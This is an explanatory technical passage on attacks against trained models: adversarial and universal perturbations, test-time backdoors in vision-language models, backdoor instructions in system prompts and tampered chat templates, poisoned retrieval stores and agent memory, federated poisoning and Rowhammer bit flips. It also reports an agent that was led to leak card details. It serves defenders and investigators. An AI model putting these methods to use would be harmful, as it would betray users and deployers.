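An attacker with no access to the training data, the code or the weights can still choose what to feed the finished model. Training, as before, searches for weights w that make the loss L(f_w(x), y) small, where y is the correct label for the input x. An attacker who makes adversarial examples leaves the weights alone and searches for a perturbation δ that makes the loss large:

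maximise over δ: L(f_w(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is meant to keep the change small enough that y is still the right answer. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image papers usually write ε as a fraction of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, so "ℓ∞, 8/255" means the attacker may shift every colour value by up to eight steps.

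In this untargeted form, the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label y* and minimises L(f_w(x + δ), y*) instead.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly perceptible perturbations that could fool deep image networks, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers had already fooled linear spam filters in 2004, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

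### A linear example

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative. In this example, the image has 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total), each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the clean image scores +1.0.

The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. (This ignores pixels that are already fully dark or bright.) Every one of these changes lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, and together they lower it by 1.176:

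1.0 − 784 × 0.05 × 0.03 = −0.176

The answer flips to "7", although no pixel has changed by more than 3% of its range, or about eight steps in 255. The signs of the changes matter much more than their size. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.04.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule that changing each of n input values by ε can move the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. An attacker can therefore move the score further on images with more pixels, without changing each pixel any more. When Goodfellow et al. tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% (ℓ∞, ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale).

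### One step or many

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. It does have a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and an attacker can compute it with the same procedure that developers use in training. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

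For the linear classifier above, this gives exactly the attack just worked out. In 2014, it gave one undefended neural network an error rate of 89.4% on the MNIST handwritten digits, again with ε = 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, where the network is exactly linear. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The worked example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

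Because the network is not linear, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide after one big step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x_next = Π(x_now + α × sign(gradient of L at x_now))

where α is the step size and Π pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. For a few images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. They also accepted that much worse perturbations might exist in places the search never reached, so a model that survives PGD has not been shown to be safe from every δ within the limit.

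### Computing the attack without seeing the model

Both methods need the gradient, and so full access to the model. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate it. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can brighten one pixel slightly, query again and see how the score changes. Doing this for every pixel of the small image above would take 784 queries per step, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so practical methods use fewer queries. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can take a random walk along the boundary between two answers, keeping only the steps that still produce the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand near-identical pictures from one account should be visible in the server's logs.

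A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses full access to it to compute the perturbation, and sends the perturbed input to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Attackers usually compute the perturbation on several substitutes at once so that it does not depend on the quirks of one.

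Criminals may use simple methods to make adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation. These still count as adversarial examples because the attackers altered the input and left the model unchanged.

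### Perturbations that work on many inputs

A perturbation computed for one image has to be recomputed for the next. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead looked for a single perturbation v that changes a classifier's label on most images. Their method starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever adding v leaves an image's label unchanged, the method finds the smallest addition to v that would change the label, adds it, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this until v changes the labels of enough of the sample images.

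"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports a test of perturbations computed for six networks from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and applied to 50,000 others. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on the network. These are historical figures for undefended networks, and they count any change of label, even on an image the network had already misclassified. A perturbation computed from only 500 images still changed over 30% of labels on one network. The perturbations also transferred between networks, and the one computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five.

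The networks misclassified most perturbed pictures under a few "dominant labels", which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect cover large regions of the space of possible images. Nobody had trained these networks to respond to the perturbation, so it was not a backdoor trigger, although it closely resembled one because it sent many different pictures to the same label. The attackers also had not chosen the labels.

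Patches are the physical counterpart. The attacker can change the pixels in a small area by any amount but must leave the rest alone. A printed patch also has to work from different angles and distances and in different light, so the attacker optimises it over many simulated views. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs that mislead a sign classifier. In the backdoor experiment of Gu and colleagues, a sticky note on a stop sign also fooled a classifier, but only because the network had learned from poisoned data to respond to such notes. An investigator could not tell from a photograph of the sign which attack it was, but might be able to by running the photograph through a model known to be clean.

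Text can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, because a word is either changed or not. Attackers therefore limit the length of an added string or require the sentence to keep its meaning. Some search for one string that causes the same kind of failure when added to many inputs, including requests to a language model. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) cites versions of this attack for both text and speech. Several papers call these strings "universal adversarial triggers", which can lead readers to confuse them with backdoor triggers, although they work on unpoisoned models.

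### Why t_set = t_act is a simplification

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation once and then add it to any picture, but each picture is a separate attack with its own t_set = t_act. Computing the perturbation is preparation, just as it is for a single image, so the date of computation is not t_set. If the attacker computes it in January and first uses it in June, someone who searches the target system in May will find no trace of it.

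The equation leaves out preparation and represents the input as arriving in an instant. A patch may be on a road sign for a week before a particular car drives past. The sign is not part of the car, so for that car the attack begins when its camera photographs the patch. By contrast, a film on the camera's lens, like the one Lu and colleagues propose for their universal perturbation, alters the target system from the day someone applies it.

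### How robust image classifiers are now

Researchers usually measure robustness as accuracy under attack, so a higher figure is better for the defender. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leading results as of July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

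| Dataset | Norm and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four leading models were trained for robustness. They date from 2024, and the leaderboard has nothing newer, so it may lag behind the best work. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, but its abstract omits the norm and ε, so the figure cannot safely be compared with 62.12%. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against the ℓ∞ attacks of the time.

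Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a model that reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a record at the time. People also misclassified many of the perturbed pictures that this model got wrong. In such cases the perturbation has changed what the picture shows, and the original label is no longer clearly right. A score of 100% may therefore be neither achievable nor worth aiming for.

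A robust classifier also does not necessarily sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which scored 62.3% under AutoAttack (ℓ∞, 4/255, on 1,000 images). They generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the four disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%).

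That result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it sounds. When two classifiers disagree and a person must side with one of them, the average is bound to be 50%, so the experiment shows only that none of the four did better than the others. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who isn't limited to small changes still has many ways to fool a robust classifier, and a RobustBench score doesn't measure robustness to such attacks.

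### Adversarial images and multimodal models

The companies behind the leading multimodal models do not release the weights, so attackers rely on transfer. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models describe one photograph as if it were another. Using five open models as substitutes, they adjusted the first photograph over 300 small steps until the substitutes' internal representations of it resembled those of the second, both as a whole and in local detail. While doing so, they also varied the brightness and colour balance so that the perturbation would not depend on how one model handles light.

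In August 2026 the attack was tested on five commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs for each and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. The best earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same models. These figures are not comparable with those from RobustBench, because the limit is four times looser than RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, the attacker needs the model to give a particular wrong answer, and nobody outside the companies can see the models.

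Success rates also depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues had each model caption both the perturbed photograph and the one it was supposed to resemble. Another model rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results with a threshold of 0.9. Both papers tested FOA-Attack, an earlier method of Jia and colleagues, on GPT-5.4, and the average similarity was almost identical, at 0.296 and 0.300. The success rate was 29.6% with the 0.5 threshold and 0.6% with the 0.9 threshold. Most successes at 0.5 are therefore captions that share a subject with the target photograph but differ in detail. That could be enough for an attacker who only needs the model to report the wrong object.

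*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that the attack also works outside a laboratory's test software, on the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described a perturbed picture of a panda as a dog, and another of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. Researchers are also working on universal versions, as in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026).

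### Signs of an adversarial attack in a paper or incident report

- The attacked model is somebody else's finished product, or one that the researchers trained on clean data. The threat model lists access to gradients, queries or substitute models, but no way of changing the training data or the weights.
- The results come with a norm and ε, or with the size of a patch. Counts of steps or queries are further evidence. There is no poison rate, unless the paper compares the attack with a backdoor.
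- The main figure is often accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy. Papers on multimodal models and universal perturbations more often report a success or "fooling" rate, where a high number favours the attacker.
- The vocabulary includes "evasion", "robustness", "PGD", "AutoAttack" or "transferability". The word "trigger" proves nothing by itself, since writers on universal text strings use it too.
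- In an incident, the failure follows the input. The same file also fools a fresh copy of the developer's original release, and may fool unrelated models. It must be the exact file, because resizing or compressing a picture can weaken the perturbation.
- Once the altered input is gone, the system works normally, and there is nothing in it to repair. The weakness is still there, though, and the attacker can come back with another input.

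## Classifying attacks that plant a trigger after training

After training, an attacker can still leave something in the system that a trigger later activates, as in a backdoor, without touching the training data. Dividing attacks only into training attacks and test attacks handles these cases badly, because it leaves out what the attacker left behind and how long it lasts. The attacks below use different carriers, from images and prompts to the weights of a running model.

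### AnyDoor: setup in the image, activation in the text

AnyDoor is the method that Lu and colleagues used for their test-time backdoor. To find a perturbation that leaves ordinary answers alone but produces the attacker's answer when the question contains the trigger word, the attacker takes K pairs of images and questions and minimises a sum of two losses:

minimise over A: average over k of [ w₁ × L(M(A(V_k), T(Q_k)), attacker's answer) + w₂ × L(M(A(V_k), Q_k), M(V_k, Q_k)) ]

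M is the model, A adds the same perturbation to every image V_k, and T puts the trigger into the question Q_k. The first loss is large when a question with the trigger fails to get the attacker's answer. The second is large when a question without the trigger gets a different answer from the one the model gives for the unaltered image. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two losses, and both are 1 by default. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the model's own answers to clean images serve as the reference.

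AnyDoor minimises almost the same sum that a data poisoner gets the victim's training run to minimise, but it adjusts pixels and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same two terms, but starts from a finished model and adjusts its weights, keeping each within a small distance of its original value. With a limit of 0.01, between 92% and 100% of triggered texts got the attacker's label on three datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The attacker edits a checkpoint before anyone uses it, so this is an ordinary backdoor attack, even though the title contains the word "adversarial" and the method is projected gradient descent.

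Lu and colleagues put the setup in the image because pixels can be adjusted in many ways, and the activation in the text because anyone can type a word at the right moment. Some later evidence supports using text for activation. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports tests in which researchers poisoned about 1% of the training data of vision-language models. Text triggers worked almost every time. Success rates for image triggers depended heavily on the method, with some never exceeding 37% and others reaching nearly 100%. These backdoors were in the weights, so the evidence for AnyDoor is indirect.

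*Under the Skin* argues the opposite, that text triggers are hard to use because they must fit naturally into a sentence, while an attacker can lay a pattern over any image. Each argument seems right for a different kind of attacker. A malicious user who types their own question doesn't need it to sound natural, but someone who has to slip a word into another person's text needs that word to fit.

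Lu and colleagues ran their main tests on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. They tried perturbing the whole image, four corner patches, or a border. They computed each perturbation on 40 or 80 image-question pairs and tested it on 200 others. They counted an attack as successful only if the model output the attacker's sentence exactly. The table shows some of the results for VQAv2, a dataset of photographs with questions.

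| Perturbation | Pairs used to compute it | Success with trigger | BLEU-4 without trigger | ROUGE-L without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, width 6 | 40 | 89.5% | 45.1 | 73.1 |
| Border, width 8 | 80 | 92.0% | 41.6 | 70.6 |
| Corner patches, width 32 | 40 | 3.0% | 60.1 | 80.2 |
| Corner patches, width 32 | 80 | 50.5% | 25.2 | 59.4 |
| Corner patches, width 48 | 40 | 87.5% | 44.9 | 68.8 |
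| Whole image, ε = 32/255 | 40 | 52.5% | 34.3 | 65.4 |
| Whole image, ε = 48/255 | 80 | 84.0% | 30.2 | 63.2 |

The 3% success rate for small corner patches is not typical of small patches, which succeeded 65% and 85% of the time on the other two datasets. Using more pairs did not always help, and on one dataset it cut the success rate of the larger patches from 96% to 70%. Lu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

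BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the reference answer, and a perfect match scores 100 on both. The width-6 border scored 45.1 and 73.1 on ordinary questions, so it preserved normal behaviour only partly. Even the corner patches that almost never worked changed the wording of many answers. A reworded answer can still be right, which makes these scores a poor measure of error. Two other models, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, give short answers that leave less room for rewording, yet without the trigger they matched the reference exactly in only 60.5% and 73.0% of cases. Someone who asked the same camera the same questions every day might well notice that the answers had changed.

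The 89.5% success rate also depends on the trigger and on what the attacker wants the model to write. Success averaged 65.1% over ten random pairs of trigger and target answer. It fell to 46.5% when the target was a function call, which is what an attacker would want from a model that controls software. Cropping and resizing the images made little difference, but random noise cut success from 95.5% to 45.5% on one dataset.

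In these tests, the image and the question reach the model together. The results therefore show that the answer depends on the trigger, but not that a pattern on a lens would still work days later in different light.

No published work appears to have re-tested AnyDoor on newer models. The transfer attacks of August 2026 succeeded against current commercial models, but their perturbations had no trigger and each was made for one photograph. AnyDoor also requires the target model's gradients, and therefore full access to its weights. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) nevertheless lists AnyDoor as a black-box attack, perhaps because the attacker needs no access to training.

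*Under the Skin* uses a perturbed image to activate a text backdoor already in the model's weights. This works because multimodal models turn words and image patches into the same kind of vector before the language model processes them. The attacker searches for a perturbation that gives some patch almost the same vector as the trigger word, and the model then responds as if the word were in the question. The attacker has to know the original trigger and the model's parameters but need not have planted the backdoor. t_set is still the date on which someone planted it.

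### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Language models follow instructions, so an attacker can describe the backdoor in words. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) describes instruction backdoors, in which the attacker uses the prompt to tell the model to give a certain label whenever the input contains a certain word. An attacker can also put worked examples in the prompt that pair the trigger with the attacker's answer, and leave the model to infer the rule.

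*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on text classification. It spread the test inputs evenly over the classes and included those that already belonged to the attacker's class, so even a clean model would show an attack success rate of about 50% on a task with two classes and 17% on one with six.

Against that baseline, poisoned examples achieved little on the larger models. On a two-class sentiment task, one to three poisoned examples gave success rates of 51% to 52% with Llama 3.1 70B and at most 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Longer lists of poisoned examples might do better. Direct instructions worked far more reliably. Wang and colleagues put one into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. With a one-word trigger, the attack succeeded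 92.5% to 100% of the time on all five datasets. Wang and colleagues think stronger models are more exposed to this attack because they follow instructions better, though the study did not isolate that cause.

How long such a backdoor lasts depends on where the attacker puts the text:

- If the attacker types the instruction and the trigger in one message, then t_set = t_act and the attack is ordinary prompt injection.
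- If the instruction enters early in a conversation and the trigger comes later, the setup lasts until the conversation ends or the text drops out of what the model can read.
- If the instruction is in the system prompt of a customised chatbot that other people use, t_set is the day the attacker saved it, and it lasts until someone edits the prompt.

A soft prompt is a list of numeric vectors, rather than words, that a developer trains for one task and places in front of each input. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* describes an attack that trains these vectors to link a trigger to a label. This training leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and the backdoor disappears when the user unloads the soft prompt. For a victim who loads a backdoored soft prompt into a finished model, t_set is the moment of loading.

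### Tampered chat templates

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of text a language model processes, with markers showing who wrote each message. It comes with the model and runs on every request. GGUF, a common format for compressed open models, stores the template and the weights in the same file. Volunteers make many of the GGUF files that people use. Anyone can download such a file, edit the template to plant a trigger, and upload the result without changing the weights.

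Two groups published versions of this attack in 2026, and they differ in what detects the trigger. Wang and colleagues' template adds the same instruction to every request, so the model itself must detect the trigger. Results on six open models ranged from near-perfect to useless. With a one-word trigger, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label 99.6% of the time on the two-class sentiment task and 35.6% on a six-class task. Mistral Small stayed at chance on the six-class task. Clean accuracy usually changed little, but the permanent instruction sometimes lowered it. Mistral Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77.25% to 51.75%.

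(The results for Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek come from the same paper, but they are not tests of a tampered template. Wang and colleagues treated those models' templates as out of reach and put the instruction straight into the system prompt.)

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which code in the chat template searches the user's latest message for the trigger and adds a hidden instruction only if it finds one. Otherwise the model receives exactly the text that the original template would have produced, so testing on clean inputs cannot expose the backdoor.

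The experiment covered 18 open models, using a clean and a tampered template, each with and without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy on factual questions was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the tampered template and the trigger. The trigger alone and the tampered template alone each changed accuracy by less than two points on average, so the phrase itself was not confusing the models. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible.

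Fogel and colleagues also tested models working as agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the triggered attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral 8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS 20B and 19.2% with Qwen3 8B. Without the trigger, the success rate never exceeded 0.8%. In a separate demonstration, the trigger was the appearance of a checkout form, so the user supplied it by having an agent shop online. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

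The abstract's claim that the attack bypassed every defence tested in these benchmarks is slightly too strong. On the second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral 8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, although it also made the agent fail every ordinary task. Neither group's templates set off the security scans of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 40 of their templates five times each, it flagged only five templates at least once, though a newer model might do better.

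Wang and colleagues classify this attack as a "testing-time" backdoor, and Fogel and colleagues call theirs an inference-time backdoor. Both names are based on when the template runs, but the attacker finishes the work before the victim downloads the file. For the victim's system, t_set is the day somebody installs the file, just as a perturbation computed in January has no t_set until someone uses it. The carrier is code, and the setup survives restarts and copying until someone replaces the template.

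By the definitions used so far, a tampered template is both a backdoor attack, because the trigger-dependent behaviour is in place before the victim uses the model, and a test-time backdoor, because the attacker doesn't change the training data or weights. Knowing when the template was tampered with is more useful to an investigator than either label, since it points to the downloaded file.

### Text in a retrieval store or an agent's memory

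Many systems give a language model documents to consult, or let an agent save notes for later. An attacker who adds text to those documents or notes can influence answers long afterwards. In their comparison of attacks, Fogel and colleagues explain why this works by citing earlier findings that models cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from text in a retrieved document or a tool's output. The standard AgentDojo tests use the same weakness by hiding the attacker's instruction in an email, calendar entry or web page that the agent handles during its task.

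The setup time, t_set, is the moment the system stores the text. If an attacker publishes a web page in March and a company's search index first copies it in May, t_set is in May. A system that fetches live pages stores nothing in advance, so the page takes effect as soon as the model processes it. The same page can therefore be a delayed attack on one system and an immediate attack on another.

Planted text takes effect only if a query retrieves it and the model then acts on it. An attacker can write a document that matches only queries with a particular phrase, and that phrase works as a trigger. More often, any question on the topic will retrieve the document. Whether to call a whole topic a trigger is largely a matter of taste, but an evaluation should report separately how often the text is retrieved and how often the model acts on it once retrieved. An overall success rate of 40% could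 mean that the system often fails to retrieve the document or that the model often fails to act on it, and these problems need different fixes.

The delay is easier to see when an assistant has memory. Suppose an attacker tells an assistant something in one session, and the assistant saves it as a note without any change to its weights. If a later request retrieves the note, the harmful behaviour appears in a conversation the attacker never took part in. If users share the memory, the behaviour could affect someone else.

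Planted text can also outlast the model. A company that replaces its language model usually keeps its documents and notes, so text planted in them may still work on the new model. Reinstalling the old model from a clean copy does not remove the text either. The attack stays in place until someone deletes the text and any copies or summaries the system has made of it.

### Models that learn while people use them

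Test-time poisoning alters the weights of a model that adapts during use. The test-time poisoning attacks by Cong and colleagues and by Su and colleagues have no trigger, so they are not backdoors. An attack that taught an adapting model to respond to a trigger would be a backdoor planted after deployment, but it would not be a test-time backdoor, because the definition excludes attacks that change the weights.

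In federated learning, many devices help train one shared model. Each device trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server combines. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* gives the example of Google training word-prediction models on data that stays on users' phones. People type with the current version while their phones help train the next, so the product is still being trained while it is in use.

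In federated learning, a participant can plant a backdoor through the updates it sends. According to Abbasi and colleagues, a single malicious participant can sometimes push a poisoned model onto everyone else. Attackers can also divide the trigger pattern among several participants so that no single contribution looks odd. The setup time is the round in which the server combines the malicious update with the rest. This round comes before the next version is used but long after the product's launch, so a report that states only "training time" or only "deployment" will mislead some readers. The backdoor then lasts as long as any other backdoor in the weights.

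### Bit flips in the memory of a running model

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and changing one of the bits that set the number's scale can make a tiny weight enormous. An attacker can sometimes cause such changes without permission to write to that memory. In the best-known technique, Rowhammer, software accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes a typical case, in which the attacker and the victim run programs on the same server, and the victim's program has just loaded its weights into memory.

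Random bit flips usually just break a model. To make a backdoor, the attacker has to find bits that, when flipped, change how the model handles triggered inputs but not other inputs. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) report that early methods needed tens or hundreds of flips, and show that one can be enough in a full-precision model. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit attack on quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save space.

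*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacker wanted the robot to fail at its task whenever the trigger, a red mug, was in view.

The attack uses features the model already has. Zhao and colleagues found that a few internal channels were enough to tell whether the mug was present. They chose one channel and searched for 60 bit flips in its incoming weights that would make it respond strongly to parts of the image showing the mug and negatively to everything else. The next operation shrinks negative values almost to zero, so the channel has little effect when there is no mug. Up to eight more flips in a single weight of the following layer then amplify the channel's signal enough to disrupt the robot's movements.

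The tests covered two robot models on four sets of simulated tasks. With the red mug in view, the flipped models completed between 0% and 9.9% of tasks, compared with 75.5% to 97.2% for the originals. Without the red mug, success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in scenes with no added objects and by at most 6 points in scenes with other objects. The trigger was not perfectly specific. With an orange mug in view, one model's success rate was between 65% and 83%, depending on how the mug was turned, while most other colours left it above 90%.

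Flipping the same number of random bits reduced success to zero in every condition, so the conditional behaviour came from the choice of bits. The attacker can make the robot fail but cannot choose what it does instead.

Zhao and colleagues report no test on real memory chips, which is a serious gap. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that memory differs from device to device, so an attacker can't count on flipping the particular bits a backdoor needs. Making 68 specific flips on one chip would be hard, but in one test, 38 flips (30 in the first stage plus the usual eight) were enough to bring task success below 10% with the mug in view. A one-bit attack demands much less of the hardware, although the attacker still needs a suitable bit in a suitable place.

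When an attacker flips bits in a running system, t_set is the moment the bits change, and the carrier is the copy of the weights in memory. The file on disk doesn't change, so comparing it with the developer's original won't reveal the backdoor, and restarting the program from that file removes it. A tampered template, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and survives restarts.

However, the carrier alone does not show when an attack was set up. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack in which bit flips occur during fine-tuning, and the altered weights become part of the finished model. In another attack, the attacker trains and releases a model that behaves well but is built so that one later bit flip will activate a hidden backdoor. Until that flip, the malicious training is harmless, and anyone who tests the model will find it sound. This attack has two setup dates, one in training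 and one in use, and a careful description should include both.

### Whether to call these attacks backdoors

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey, says backdoor attacks can occur at every stage "except the model test stage to stay silent". "Test stage" seems to mean the developer's own checks on a finished model, when an attacker would want the backdoor to remain inactive. It can't mean everything after training, because the survey has a category for post-deployment backdoors that includes bit flips during inference.

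The survey does distinguish backdoor triggers from universal perturbations. It describes a universal perturbation as a "ghost" backdoor because the weakness already exists in a clean model. An attacker can choose any trigger for a backdoor, but has to compute a universal perturbation to suit the model. AnyDoor has features of both. The attacker can choose the trigger word fairly freely but has to compute the image pattern, and the model stays clean throughout. If a backdoor must involve a change to the model, AnyDoor is an adversarial attack that takes effect only when the trigger word is present.

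Later writers are more inclined to classify by behaviour. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists AnyDoor as an inference-phase backdoor attack, and Abbasi and colleagues have a category for injection at inference. Their reason is that an evaluation covering only poisoned datasets and checkpoints will miss attacks that arrive while the model is running. Li, Meng and colleagues also divide backdoors into training-stage and inference-stage, and class their own bit-flip attack as inference-stage. This classification is easier to justify because the flip actually changes the model.

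Prompt-based attacks are sometimes also called prompt injection. Wang and colleagues call BadTemplate a backdoor but write that it essentially belongs to the broader class of prompt injection. Fogel and colleagues separate the two because prompt injection has to get the model to treat data as an instruction, whereas text from a template is part of the instructions from the start. This distinction matters for defences, since a filter on user messages never examines what the template adds. But Wang and colleagues' classification is also reasonable, because the model ends up following a hidden instruction in both cases.

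Some of this disagreement is only about words. Whatever label it uses, a description of an attack should give t_set, t_act and the carrier, and state how long the setup lasts. These facts are easier to agree on than the label, and they are what a defender needs. For the shopping agent, the description would be: "The tampered template entered the system when the developer installed the model file. It took effect when a checkout form appeared, and will do so each time one appears until someone replaces the template." A defender can then tell which file to check without deciding whether the attack was a backdoor or a prompt injection.

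| Attack | Names in use | When (t_set) | Carrier | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyDoor on a camera | Test-time backdoor, inference-phase backdoor | The pattern goes onto the lens | Sensor | Someone removes the pattern |
| Instruction in a chatbot's system prompt | Instruction backdoor, prompt injection | The attacker saves the prompt | Stored text | Someone edits the prompt |
| Tampered chat template | Training-free or inference-time backdoor, prompt injection | The victim installs the file | Code | Someone replaces the template |
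| Note in an agent's memory | Memory poisoning, prompt injection | The system saves the note | Stored text | Someone deletes every copy |
| Malicious update in federated learning | Model poisoning, backdoor | The server combines the update with others | Weights | Someone removes the behaviour from the weights |
| Bit flips in a running model | Post-deployment or inference-stage backdoor | The bits change | Weights in memory | The program reloads the original file |

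## Listing what the attacker can change, see and query

Knowing when an attacker set up an attack narrows down the access they must have had. Someone who poisoned a training set could add examples to it, and someone who put a film on a camera lens could reach the camera. But two attackers who both act after training can differ in access, since one may have a full copy of the weights while the other can only send images and read the model's outputs. A threat model should therefore list the attacker's access as well as when they act.

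### NIST's six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities in the part of the NIST taxonomy on predictive AI, which covers models that output a label or a number:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples.
- Model control: the attacker changes the parameters, for example by sending malicious updates in federated learning.
- Testing data control: the attacker alters inputs to the model in use, by adding either a perturbation or a backdoor trigger.
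- Source code control: the attacker modifies the code of the learning algorithm, including any third-party library it depends on.
- Query access: the attacker submits inputs and receives labels or confidence scores.
- Label limit: the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels, as in clean-label poisoning. This is a restriction rather than a power.

For generative AI, the list has only four entries. It keeps training data control, model control and query access, and adds resource control, which is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will process while running. An attacker needs this ability to plant text in a retrieval store.

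A tampered chat template has no obvious place on either list. The template is code, but it isn't part of the learning algorithm, and the generative list has no entry for code. A checklist based on the NIST lists would need an added entry for the software around the model.

### Control and knowledge

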